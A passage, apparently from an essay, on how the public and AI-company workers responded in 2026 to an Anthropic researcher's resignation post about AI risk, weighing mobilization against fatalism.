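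The public has fewer options than the employees do. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's post left people anxious without telling them what to do. The post had given AI researchers something to do, but most people who saw it did not work at an AI company. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days after the post, but that attention could lead to either political pressure or fatalism.

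AI workers therefore mobilized a good deal in 2026, though with some resignation about whether any one company can stop. But true fatalists would be the hardest to find, because someone who thinks nothing they do will matter has little reason to sign a letter, give up shares or call a reporter.
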